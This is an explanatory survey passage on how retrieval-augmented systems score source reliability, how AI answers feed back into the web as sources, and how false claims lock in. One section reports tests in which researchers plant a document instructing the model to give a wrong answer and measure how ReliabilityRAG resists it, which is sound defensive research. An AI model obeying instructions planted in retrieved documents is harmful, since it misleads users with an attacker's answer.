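This extends a voting method from Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. In the simplest model they discuss, a worker who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. With *N* possible answers, the chance of giving the right one then exceeds the chance of giving any particular wrong one by

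w − (1 − w)/(N − 1) = (Nw − 1)/(N − 1).

RA-RAG weights each source in proportion to its accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing, so a source that guesses at random gets a weight of 0. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets 7.1 and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1.

Hwang and colleagues give the example of asking when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Three of six sources had no answer. Two said November 2018, with agreement scores of 0.26 and 0.32, and one said November 2017, with a score of 0.89. An unweighted vote picks 2018, but the weighted vote picks the correct answer, 2017, by 4.34 to 1.48.

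Querying every source would be slow, so RA-RAG answers a user's question by starting with the highest-scoring source and working down until four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four highest-scoring sources regardless of relevance gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

### Why it survives a majority of bad sources

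Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on artificial sources built from three collections of questions. Each source had relevant documents for about 60% of the questions. They used 200 questions to estimate the scores and another 1,400 to test the answers. Each score is therefore based on about 120 answers, with a standard error of roughly three to five percentage points.

In one set of RA-RAG tests, the sources' reliabilities were drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. About 31% of such sources are wrong more often than right. RA-RAG beat the plain vote and the other RAG systems tested, and did nearly as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities.

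The harder tests used nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one collection, with Llama 3 as the model.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

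With seven bad sources, RA-RAG did exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, so mistaken trust explains little of its drop in accuracy from the first row. The two good sources often lack relevant information, and on 16% of questions neither has any.

As in truth discovery, a majority of bad sources can lose if their votes split among many wrong answers. To make the false documents, Hwang and colleagues generated nine wrong answers for each question, and each source that was due to be wrong picked one at random, independently of the others. Two bad sources that both answer therefore agree only 10% of the time, while two good ones agree 81% of the time. With seven bad sources, a question receives an average of 1.5 correct votes and 3.9 false ones, but the false votes are spread over nine answers, at about 0.4 each.

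Suppose instead that all the false documents on a question gave the same wrong answer, as they would if the bad sources copied from one another. Two bad sources would then agree 82% of the time, as often as two good ones. The 3.9 false votes would usually outnumber the 1.5 correct ones, and the bad sources would end up with weights of about 7 and the good ones with weights of about 0. The benchmark therefore doesn't test copying, and nothing in RA-RAG's formula would prevent the error. In the five-source example from the discussion of truth discovery, its weights let the three copiers win the disputed questions by 12 to 3, and the result is again a fixed point.

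RA-RAG may also introduce shared errors of its own, because the same language model reads every source. If the model misreads a common phrase the same way each time, the sources will appear to agree. The filter should catch some of these cases, but it is also a model and may make mistakes.

### Three real sources

Hwang and colleagues also tried the scoring on two politicians and an account that posts breaking news on X. They turned each claim into a yes/no question and used the top 20 Google News results as the other sources. They took the true answers for the politicians' claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and checked the account's posts themselves.

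| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Individual claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| User A on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

These estimates are good, and the one for Politician A shows that the method can recognise a source that is wrong most of the time. But the test is easier than it looks, because PolitiFact had already judged all the politicians' claims, and a news search may well return its verdict or an article reporting it. Hwang and colleagues attribute the high accuracy for the politicians to the amount of public information about their claims, and the lower accuracy for User A to a lack of other coverage of recent events. They expect specialised topics to be difficult for the same reason. About a fifth of the judgments behind User A's estimate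 were wrong, but the estimate was off by only eight points, probably because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a subtler measure of agreement that removes credit for empty agreement but still rewards copying. The method scores a source on claims drawn only from other sources' documents, so the source can't choose what it is tested on. The score is how often two sources agree about the same claim minus how often their verdicts match on different claims. Two sources that support every claim match 100% of the time on both counts and score 0. Two copies of a list that supports half the claims match 100% of the time on the same claim and about 50% on different ones, so they score 0.5, as high as two perfect and independent sources would. The paper's guarantees assume that sources' reports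 are independent once the truth is given.

### dRAG: scores that change with every question

RA-RAG estimates scores offline for all its sources, including those it never consults in daily use. A low score therefore doesn't prevent a source from earning a better one at the next update. However, estimating scores for 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours on a single graphics processor. Scores don't change between updates, so a good source that someone hacked would keep its high score until at least the next update.

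*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system, dRAG, that updates the scores after each question. Data owners keep their own documents, and a blockchain (a public record that no single party can alter) stores the scores. Each source has a usefulness score, *U*, which affects how often the system consults it, and a reliability score, *R*, which affects how high its documents rank.

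In the main experiments there were six sources, and both scores started at 10 for all of them. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The system draws five of the six sources, with probabilities proportional to *U*, and each returns three documents.
2. It ranks the fifteen documents by (1 − α) × relevance + α × σ(*R*), where σ rescales reliability so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The constant α was 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the test.
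3. The language model answers from the top two documents.
4. The system estimates the importance *f* of each of the two. One method measures how much the model's answer depends on each sentence. Another needs the correct answer, and measures how much each sentence helps to predict it.
5. A user, or a comparison with a known answer, determines whether the answer was correct, and the system updates the sources of those two documents.

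| The model's answer | New usefulness | New reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on the documents and is correct | U + f | R + f |
| Rests on the documents and is wrong | U + f | R − f |
| Doesn't rest on the documents | U − f | unchanged |

Suppose the top two documents come from sources A and C, with importance 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer is correct. Both of A's scores rise to 10.3 and both of C's to 10.1, while the other four sources stay at 10. The next cycle rescales reliabilities of 10.3, 10.1 and 10 to 1, 0.33 and 0, so one correct answer gives A the largest lead over the four unused sources that the formula allows. If α is 0.5 and relevance also runs from 0 to 1, no document from those four sources can now outrank one from A.

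The middle row of the table also means that a source whose false documents mislead the model loses reliability but gains usefulness, so the system consults it more often.

Lu and colleagues tested dRAG on sources whose material was between 0% and 100% false. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary RAG system answered 30.6% of questions correctly from this material. After 500 warm-up questions, dRAG reached 42.7% or 49.9%, depending on how it measured importance, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary system when all the documents were clean. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary system scored 37.4% and dRAG scored 46.6% or 43.3%, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary system with clean documents. The share of documents that came from the cleanest source grew from about 40% in the first hundred questions to more than 80% later.

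The gains shrank to between one and three percentage points when each source held only a third of the original documents. The most reliable source then often had no documents relevant to the question, but the formula still promoted its irrelevant ones. RA-RAG avoids this by skipping sources with no relevant answer.

### Can a source that starts badly return?

dRAG's scores depend on whether answers were correct, so other sources' agreement can't inflate them. If users' feedback is accurate, a leading source that is wrong most of the time will lose reliability until it falls below its rivals. A source with a low score can then move up without doing anything. It can also recover if its documents are so much more relevant that they reach the top two despite the handicap.

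Neither route is certain. Although the system draws five of the six sources, it learns only from documents that reach the top two, so it can consult a source hundreds of times without updating that source's scores. The published formulas also set no minimum for usefulness, so a source whose usefulness fell to 0 would have no chance of being drawn.

A mediocre source in the lead is a bigger problem than a bad one because *R* is a running total, not an average. Suppose every document has an importance of 1 and decides the answer. After 1,000 uses, a source that is right 60% of the time has gained 600 points and lost 400, a net gain of 200. A source that is right 90% of the time but has been used only 50 times has gained 45 and lost 5, a net gain of 40. The mediocre source stays ahead, gets used more and increases its lead, even though all the feedback was accurate. The predictive policing software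 had the same flaw in its crime counts. Dividing *R* by the number of uses would fix the comparison, but a source with an unlucky start would still need enough new chances to recover, which is the hot stove effect.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because all the sources started with equal scores and the cleanest one quickly took the lead. Lu and colleagues leave the scores' rate of convergence to future work. The obvious experiment is to start the cleanest source with a reliability of 5 and the others with 10, then count the questions until it recovers.

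One result suggests that consulting more sources helps. When dRAG used only one source per question, it did worse than an ordinary RAG system on the same polluted material. Its accuracy rose as it used more sources, up to five, but fell when it used all six.

The blockchain lets anyone verify that an update followed the rules and came from a real query, at a cost of one to three US cents per update. It can't show whether the user was right about the answer, and since several services can share the same scores, one group's mistaken feedback could affect all of them.

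### Trust scores from outside the system

A system can also avoid estimating reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of search results as a signal of reliability, on the grounds that search engines have spent decades defending their top positions against manipulation. It can also use numerical weights, such as PageRank scores or citation counts.

In the basic version, the language model answers the question from each document separately, and another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then builds a graph with a dot for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, and the language model writes the final answer from that set. If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents. For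 example, if the documents ranked 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, and so are those ranked 1, 2 and 5, it uses 1, 2 and 3.

The method uses rank only to break ties between sets of equal size. If three copies of a false article contradict two accurate ones, the copies form the largest set even if they rank last. Shen and colleagues prove that if the method detects contradictions perfectly, it keeps exactly the good documents as long as they are in the majority. They also simulated imperfect detection in the worst case, where bad documents never contradict one another, and the method still worked with about 3 bad documents out of 10, or 7 out of 20. This is a fairer test of shared falsehoods than the one for RA-RAG, although it used random graphs rather than real articles.

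Rank matters much more in longer lists. The system draws 20 random pairs of documents, favouring the top of the list, gets an answer from each pair and applies the contradiction graph to the pairs. With 50 documents and the default settings, it draws the first document about 175 times as often as the last. Shen and colleagues planted a document containing an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and varied its position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 news questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model.

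| Position of the planted document | Ordinary RAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|
| No planted document | 67 | 72 |
| 1st of 50 | 41 | 54 |
| 25th of 50 | 20 | 68 |
| 50th of 50 | 9 | 72 |

ReliabilityRAG removed nearly all the damage from a planted document in the lower half of the list, but much less when that document came first. In repeated runs, the attacker's answer came out about 22% of the time from the first position and 1% from the last. Two rival systems were better at resisting an attack from the first position, because they put no extra trust in it. (Part of the contrast comes from the model. Mistral-7B seems to pay most attention to whatever it reads last, and GPT-4o-mini without any defence still got 55% right with the planted document in 50th place.)

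The researchers chose the documents' positions themselves, so the experiments show what happens if bad documents rank low, but not that bad documents actually rank low. The "reliability" ranking in the tests was also a relevance ranking, because the researchers reordered Google's results with a program that scores relevance. They did this because the text extracts were often cut short.

### Weights by type of source

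The simplest outside signal is a weight set by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. The weights range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with government pages at 0.90 and blogs at 0.50. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.45 and ranks below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.475.

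On a collection of 120 health documents, Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain is large, but it was measured on only ten questions with no test of statistical significance, and "relevant" meant that a document was on the right topic, not that it was correct. Ten documents in the collection made false or misleading medical claims, and their share of the top five is a more direct measure of reliability. It fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14 across the ten questions, even though all ten documents were labeled as low-weight source types. For two questions, the number of false or misleading documents in the top five rose. Those with more respectable labels were harder to keep out.

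An optional rule adjusts the weights after each question. In a trial with perfect feedback, the weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995 over ten questions. The weights for blogs, user posts and AI-generated text didn't change because none of these types reached the top five. So even when the initial weights are set by hand, learning creates a small selection loop in which only source types that reach the top five have their weights adjusted.

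### What an outside signal prevents and what it imports

Using trust scores that come from outside the system and stay fixed breaks the estimation loop, because the answers the system accepts can't raise the scores of the sources that supplied them. It can also stop many copies of a document from determining the answer, if the copies have low scores and the system gives the scores more weight than the number of documents. ReliabilityRAG's basic version doesn't give the scores that much weight.

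In exchange, the system takes on the signal's errors. A search ranking reflects popularity and past clicks, so the loop may continue inside the search engine, where the RAG system can't correct it. Weights based on source type treat careful and careless blogs alike, and a retracted trial still counts as peer-reviewed until someone changes its label. These errors don't grow or shrink by themselves, and contrary evidence in the documents can't change a fixed weight. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) takes a middle course by spreading a small amount of human feedback across related documents.

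The table compares the four systems. ReliabilityRAG and the fixed weights don't update themselves, so they can't lock in early errors that way, but the outside signal they rely on may already have locked some in.

| System | Where the score comes from | When it changes | Does it control retrieval? | Was lock-in tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | Agreement between sources | In batches, before use | Yes, the system consults high-scoring sources first | No. All sources started equal and made their errors independently |
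| dRAG | Feedback on answers, scaled by each document's importance | After every question | Yes, through both the choice of sources and the ranking | No. All sources started at 10 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Search rank or supplied weights | Only when the outside signal changes | Partly, it filters documents after the search | No. The tests covered planted documents |
| Source-type weights | Set by hand | When someone edits them, or after each question with the optional rule | Partly, they reorder the 15 closest matches and keep 5 | No. The optional rule ran for ten questions with perfect feedback |

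## AI answers that become sources

A retrieval system that searches the web may eventually find text that it, or a similar system, helped to write. Suppose a chatbot repeats an error from one website. A journalist copies the answer into an article, and a blogger publishes an AI-written summary with the same error. The next chatbot finds three pages that agree, and a later model may train on all three. This publication loop existed before chatbots.

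### A joke that came back with a citation

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name Breves had made up. British newspapers and a book from a university press used the name. Wikipedia's article then cited a 2010 piece in *The Telegraph* as evidence for it. Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

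A reader who checked the claim in 2008 would have found no support for it, but a few years later would have found a national newspaper supporting it, though nobody had learned anything new about coatis. In truth-discovery terms, the newspapers were copiers, and Wikipedia counted one of them as an independent source.

The case is unusually easy to trace because nobody else could have invented the name independently and Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. It is an odd sort of falsehood, though, because a nickname becomes real if enough people use it, while a wrong date of birth stays wrong.

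### Which websites AI search engines cite

An AI search engine looks up web pages and writes an answer that links to some of them. It can cite a page only if the search returns it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tested a small OpenAI model with web search on 651 questions, each asked repeatedly, and all 22,315 pages the model cited were among its search results. Errors in the search ranking therefore limit what the model can cite.

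*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI answers cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites, while the first page of ordinary results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Across all queries, however, the AI citations were spread slightly more evenly across websites, though this difference was statistically clear against both Google and Bing only for Gemini and Grok. The AI engines also tended to cite less popular websites, and 37% of websites in the study appeared only in AI results.

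So each reader sees fewer sources, but readers as a group are not being sent to a smaller set of websites. For a single false claim, the number of sources each reader sees may matter more, because a wrong page is more likely to appear next to one that contradicts it in a list of ten results than in a list of four.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real search queries to compare Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews (the summaries that sometimes appear above them) and with GPT-4o-mini using web search.

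| | Google's first page | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per query | 9 to 10 | 7.0 on average, when one appeared | 3 (median) |
| Queries for which Wikipedia appeared | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Share of citations to encyclopaedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Share of citations to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Similarity to Google's 100 most-cited domains (1 = same list) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

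An overview appeared for only 57.8% of the queries, which partly explains the low figure for Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to cite encyclopaedias probably helps accuracy on most questions, but an error in Wikipedia, like the one about the coati, would also reach a larger share of the model's citations.

Huang and colleagues also found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less frequent in GPT-4o-mini's answers when it searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60% less frequent in AI Overviews. The comparison doesn't show whether the cited pages were more cautious than the summaries. But if a summary leaves out a source's caveats, anyone who quotes it will pass on a stronger claim than the source made, as happened with some of the citations about β amyloid.

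Other studies find that AI systems cite a few domains often and many others rarely. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains were cited only once. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 200 domains received 32.6%. The most-cited domains vary by system, with some overlap. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Google AI and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains, and DeepSeek and Qwen shared six.

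The sources ChatGPT favours do not appear to be completely locked in. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, describes marketing data in which government, research and regulators' websites rose in ChatGPT's US rankings while explanatory sites fell. The data don't reveal the cause of this shift.

### The API is a poor substitute for ChatGPT

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers. This is much easier than collecting answers from the ChatGPT website, but answers from the API and the website can cite very different sources.

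Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, asked ChatGPT and the API the same 80 questions, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5, the API's citations included only 13% of the pages and 24% of the websites that ChatGPT cited. Adding every page the API had searched, plus five pages of Google results, raised these figures to 26% and 49%. Some of the mismatch occurs because ChatGPT's own searches vary between runs. Of the pages it retrieved for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

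Studies that query a chatbot through its API can exaggerate how concentrated its citations are. In an audit of mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini cited 21 domains in English through the API, and ten of them received 97.4% of the citations. ChatGPT cited 641 domains, and the top ten received 52.0% of the citations. The API model searched the web for only about half of the requests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found little overlap between the sources the API and the chat website cited for the same prompts.

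### How varied the answers are

Chatbots' answers may repeat the same few claims even if they cite many websites. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured this in 27 models in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). They gave each model 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics, used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

Their measure is the exponential of the entropy of these groups,

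D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the answers score 4. If one of them makes up 70% and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6.

The models' diversity scores averaged about 940 without retrieved web pages and about 1,600 with them. GPT-5, the most varied system, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, because the method understates the diversity of the search results. Diversity had increased over three years in every family of models except Qwen, which counts against the idea that each generation of models must narrow what people read.

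*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the findings, reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google. In the study's own figures, Google is 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 is 15.7% less varied than Google.

A high score isn't always good, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but smaller models may also make a wider range of mistakes. Wright and colleagues also warn that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the web pages that models retrieve.

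### Different models favour the same papers

The loop would matter less if different models made different choices. In scientific citation, at least, they often don't.

Algaba and colleagues removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and asked language models to suggest the missing ones. The suggestions resembled the authors' choices in many ways but favoured papers that already had many citations more strongly. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as the papers' age and where they were published. If authors accept such suggestions, the models will strengthen preferential attachment, the tendency of highly cited papers to attract more citations.

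AI models may favour certain papers for reasons besides fame. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models from three developers chose which papers to cite from sets of blinded abstracts. All of them concentrated their citations on certain papers and persistently ignored others, while human experts given the same sets showed no comparable effect. Models from different developers agreed on the favourites almost as much as models from the same developer did.

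The researchers deliberately left out the feedback by showing the papers at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again. The experiment therefore measured the preference that would drive a loop outside the laboratory. When two models share favourites, that is a form of copying, even if neither has seen the other's output, so a second chatbot's recommendation adds much less than a second expert's.

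### AI-written pages among the sources

AI answers can become sources for later AI answers only if AI-written text reaches the web and AI systems use it. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on 19,154 of the pages that the four AI search engines cited, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

These figures are probably too low. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and the researchers didn't check the pages' accuracy. They also didn't measure how much of the web is AI-written, so the audit can't show whether the engines prefer such pages or just find many of them.

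The 25 most-cited domains supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, and nearly all the rest came from websites that the engines rarely cite. A system that follows the usual advice to draw on a wider range of sources may therefore also pick up more machine-written text. One of the larger suppliers was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so the engines that cited its 28 AI-written pages were citing another AI system's published answers.

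AI errors also get into more respectable publications. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes how a report from the accounting and consulting firm turned out to be full of AI fabrications. A model that favours well-known institutions might trust such a report more than an accurate blog.

Several studies have found that retrievers, the programs that pick documents for a question, rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with nearly the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. AI-written text tends to be predictable, and the retrievers seemed to score predictable text as more relevant than it was.

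Later results weaken both the finding and the explanation. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), perplexity did not predict which passages the retrievers preferred, and the direction of the bias depended on their training. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and passages, led retrievers to prefer AI-written text. Training on another collection, NQ320K, led them to prefer human writing, and training on a third had no consistent effect. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to training data in which superficial features of the relevant passages can resemble those of AI-written text.

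So the bias isn't inevitable, but training on AI-written collections reliably strengthened it. This could create its own loop if developers train new retrievers on a web that older ones have helped fill with AI-written text.

### Grokipedia

In 2025 Elon Musk's company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its Grok model. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answering more than a dozen test questions, on relatively obscure subjects. One answer repeated details about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already found to be false. The same false claim had passed through two consecutive steps of the loop, from one company's model to a website and then to another company's model.

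Such citations still seem to be a small part of the total. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Marketing data deserve some caution, and even a small total could matter on subjects that few other websites cover.

Grokipedia's quality remains uneven. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also credits it with finding obscure details online. The technology blog Techdirt quotes a Lawfare investigation that found Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April. Even the news that SpaceX had gone public in June was still waiting for review. Grokipedia had started checking articles and edits again by 30 September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). For about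 five months, then, readers could submit correct evidence without changing the articles that chatbots might be citing.

Grokipedia also took many of its articles from Wikipedia, as Techdirt notes. A system that finds the same claim in both may count two independent sources when there is only one.

### When returning evidence counts as new

In the lock-in model by Qiu and colleagues, people treat an AI adviser's summary of their own opinions as fresh evidence.

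The general version uses a *trust matrix*, W, with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker. An entry of 0 means that the listener ignores the speaker, and an entry of 1 means that the listener counts the speaker's evidence as fully as their own. With two people, the matrix looks like this:

| Listener | Adviser | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
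| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the amount of evidence each participant has gathered personally and *q* their total confidence, both counted in measurements. Then

q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round).

The evidence *p* grows by the same amount each round. The recycled part grows or shrinks depending on the *spectral radius* of the matrix W, the factor by which repeated multiplication by W eventually scales confidence each round. Qiu and colleagues prove that the tipping point between truth and lock-in is a spectral radius of 1. With one adviser, the spectral radius is the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so this is the same condition as in the opening section.

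The next table applies the formula to an adviser and 100 people over 100 rounds, where each person makes one measurement per round and the adviser makes none.

| Trust in each direction | Spectral radius | Each person's confidence, in measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | about 480 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2,550 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | about 756,000 |

The whole group has made only 10,000 measurements, but with trust of 0.11, each person is as confident as if the group had made 75 times as many.

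This small amount of trust is enough for lock-in because the adviser adds up 100 opinions. If it averaged them instead, giving each person a weight of 0.01, lock-in would occur only if people trusted the adviser more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so a large number of users isn't enough by itself to cause lock-in.

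A group above the tipping point becomes far too confident, but its estimate can still end up very close to the truth. When trust is 0.11, early measurements go round the loop most often, and the first 20 rounds end up with 85% of the weight however long the process continues. Those rounds contain 2,000 measurements, so if the measurements are independent and unbiased, the error in the group's final estimate is typically about 2% of the error in a single measurement.

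Early errors are much more dangerous when everyone shares them. If one faulty source misled everyone by the same amount for the first 20 rounds, 85% of the error would remain permanently, even if all later measurements were perfect. This is lock-in in the narrow sense. The coati's nickname shows how a single source can reach everyone first.

In this model, lock-in depends more on what people report to the adviser than on whether they recognise their own opinions in its broadcasts. Suppose each person subtracts their own earlier opinion from the broadcast. It still includes the other 99 people's opinions, which already contain the adviser's previous broadcasts. The product that drives the loop falls only from 100λ₁λ₂ to 99λ₁λ₂, and the trust needed for lock-in rises from 0.1 to about 0.1005. If people instead tell the adviser only what they have measured themselves, the loop disappears, because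 none of the adviser's influence comes back to it.

Real systems seem to count some repeated evidence as new. The language models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave a repeated table almost as much weight as a table from a second source. People could trace a claim by following its citations, but according to a Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite, users clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits.

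### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. For each of four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, they had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with different opinions, as well as an authority that summarised their views and broadcast the summary. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion.

The simulation uses the same model on both sides, with a built-in level of trust in the authority and no new outside evidence. One of the topics, whether a falling population is good for young people, has no agreed answer. The simulation therefore shows a loss of diversity, but it does not show whether a group would keep a false belief when facts contradicted it.

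The researchers looked for real-world evidence in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how closely related two randomly chosen concepts were. The main tests covered moral, political and religious concepts.

The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend on the main measure turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a decline after updates, but the decline was statistically significant in only two.

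Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Even a clear drop at each update would not show that the new version had learned users' beliefs and repeated them back, because a new model can change what people talk about by behaving differently. People can also discuss fewer subjects without believing anything false.

### Following one claim all the way round

The coati's nickname spread from Wikipedia into other publications, which Wikipedia then cited as support. For AI systems, researchers have observed the steps separately: models cite AI-written pages, AI fabrications appear in published reports, and models give extra weight to copies. Neither the citation audits nor the lock-in study followed a single false claim from an AI answer into other publications and then back into a later answer as support.

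The nearest case is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced in *The Conversation* in 2025. It seems to have started when a scanning error joined words from two columns of a 1950s article. Decades later it appeared in papers from Iran, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost identical in writing. Language models then learned the phrase from their training text and would complete sentences with it. More papers have used it since, and some of those uses may have come from a model, but nobody has shown that any did.

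That last step is hard to prove because most AI answers are private, change from run to run, and are rarely labelled when they end up on the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages their detector had flagged for a disclosure of AI use and found none. Invented references might be easier to trace. If a chatbot makes up a paper and it later appears in articles that other chatbots cite, each appearance is probably a copy, because nobody could have found the paper independently. Researchers would need dated records of the first answers, which chatbot companies are best placed to provide.

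## Safeguards and what each one repairs

Tracing a false claim to its origin would stop a system from counting the claim as its own support, but few systems keep the records this requires. Other safeguards work without such records, and each repairs a particular fault. For instance, reading D and E more often would not help in the five-source table, because the program already has all their answers and gives them a weight of 0.

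| Fault | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement can't show which of two camps is right | Anchors | People's time |
| Copies count as separate votes | Copy detection | Computing time, and lost votes for some honest sources |
| The system no longer reads a source it distrusts | Exploration | Some worse answers |
| Scores depend on how often the system looked | Reweighting | Noisier scores |
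| A score rests on very few checks | Confidence intervals | More checks before a decision |
| A source has changed since the system judged it | Forgetting | Loss of earned trust |

### Anchors

An *anchor* is a claim or source that someone has independently confirmed to be correct, and that the system holds fixed while it estimates the rest. Suppose people check some of the four answers that the copiers got wrong in the five-source table, and the program again starts from equal weights. It now has the checked answers right from the first round, but it still accepts the copiers' wrong answers on the rest.

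| Disputed answers fixed | New weight of A, B and C | New weight of D and E | Next vote on the other disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | wrong, 3.0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | wrong, 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | wrong, 1.8 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | tie, 1.2 to 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | none left |

Two anchors leave the error in place, three give a tie on the last question, and four remove it. By then people have supplied all four answers. The program does gain the right weights, so D and E will outvote the copiers by 1.6 to 0.6 the next time they both disagree with them. Checking any of the other six answers achieves nothing, because the program already has them right.

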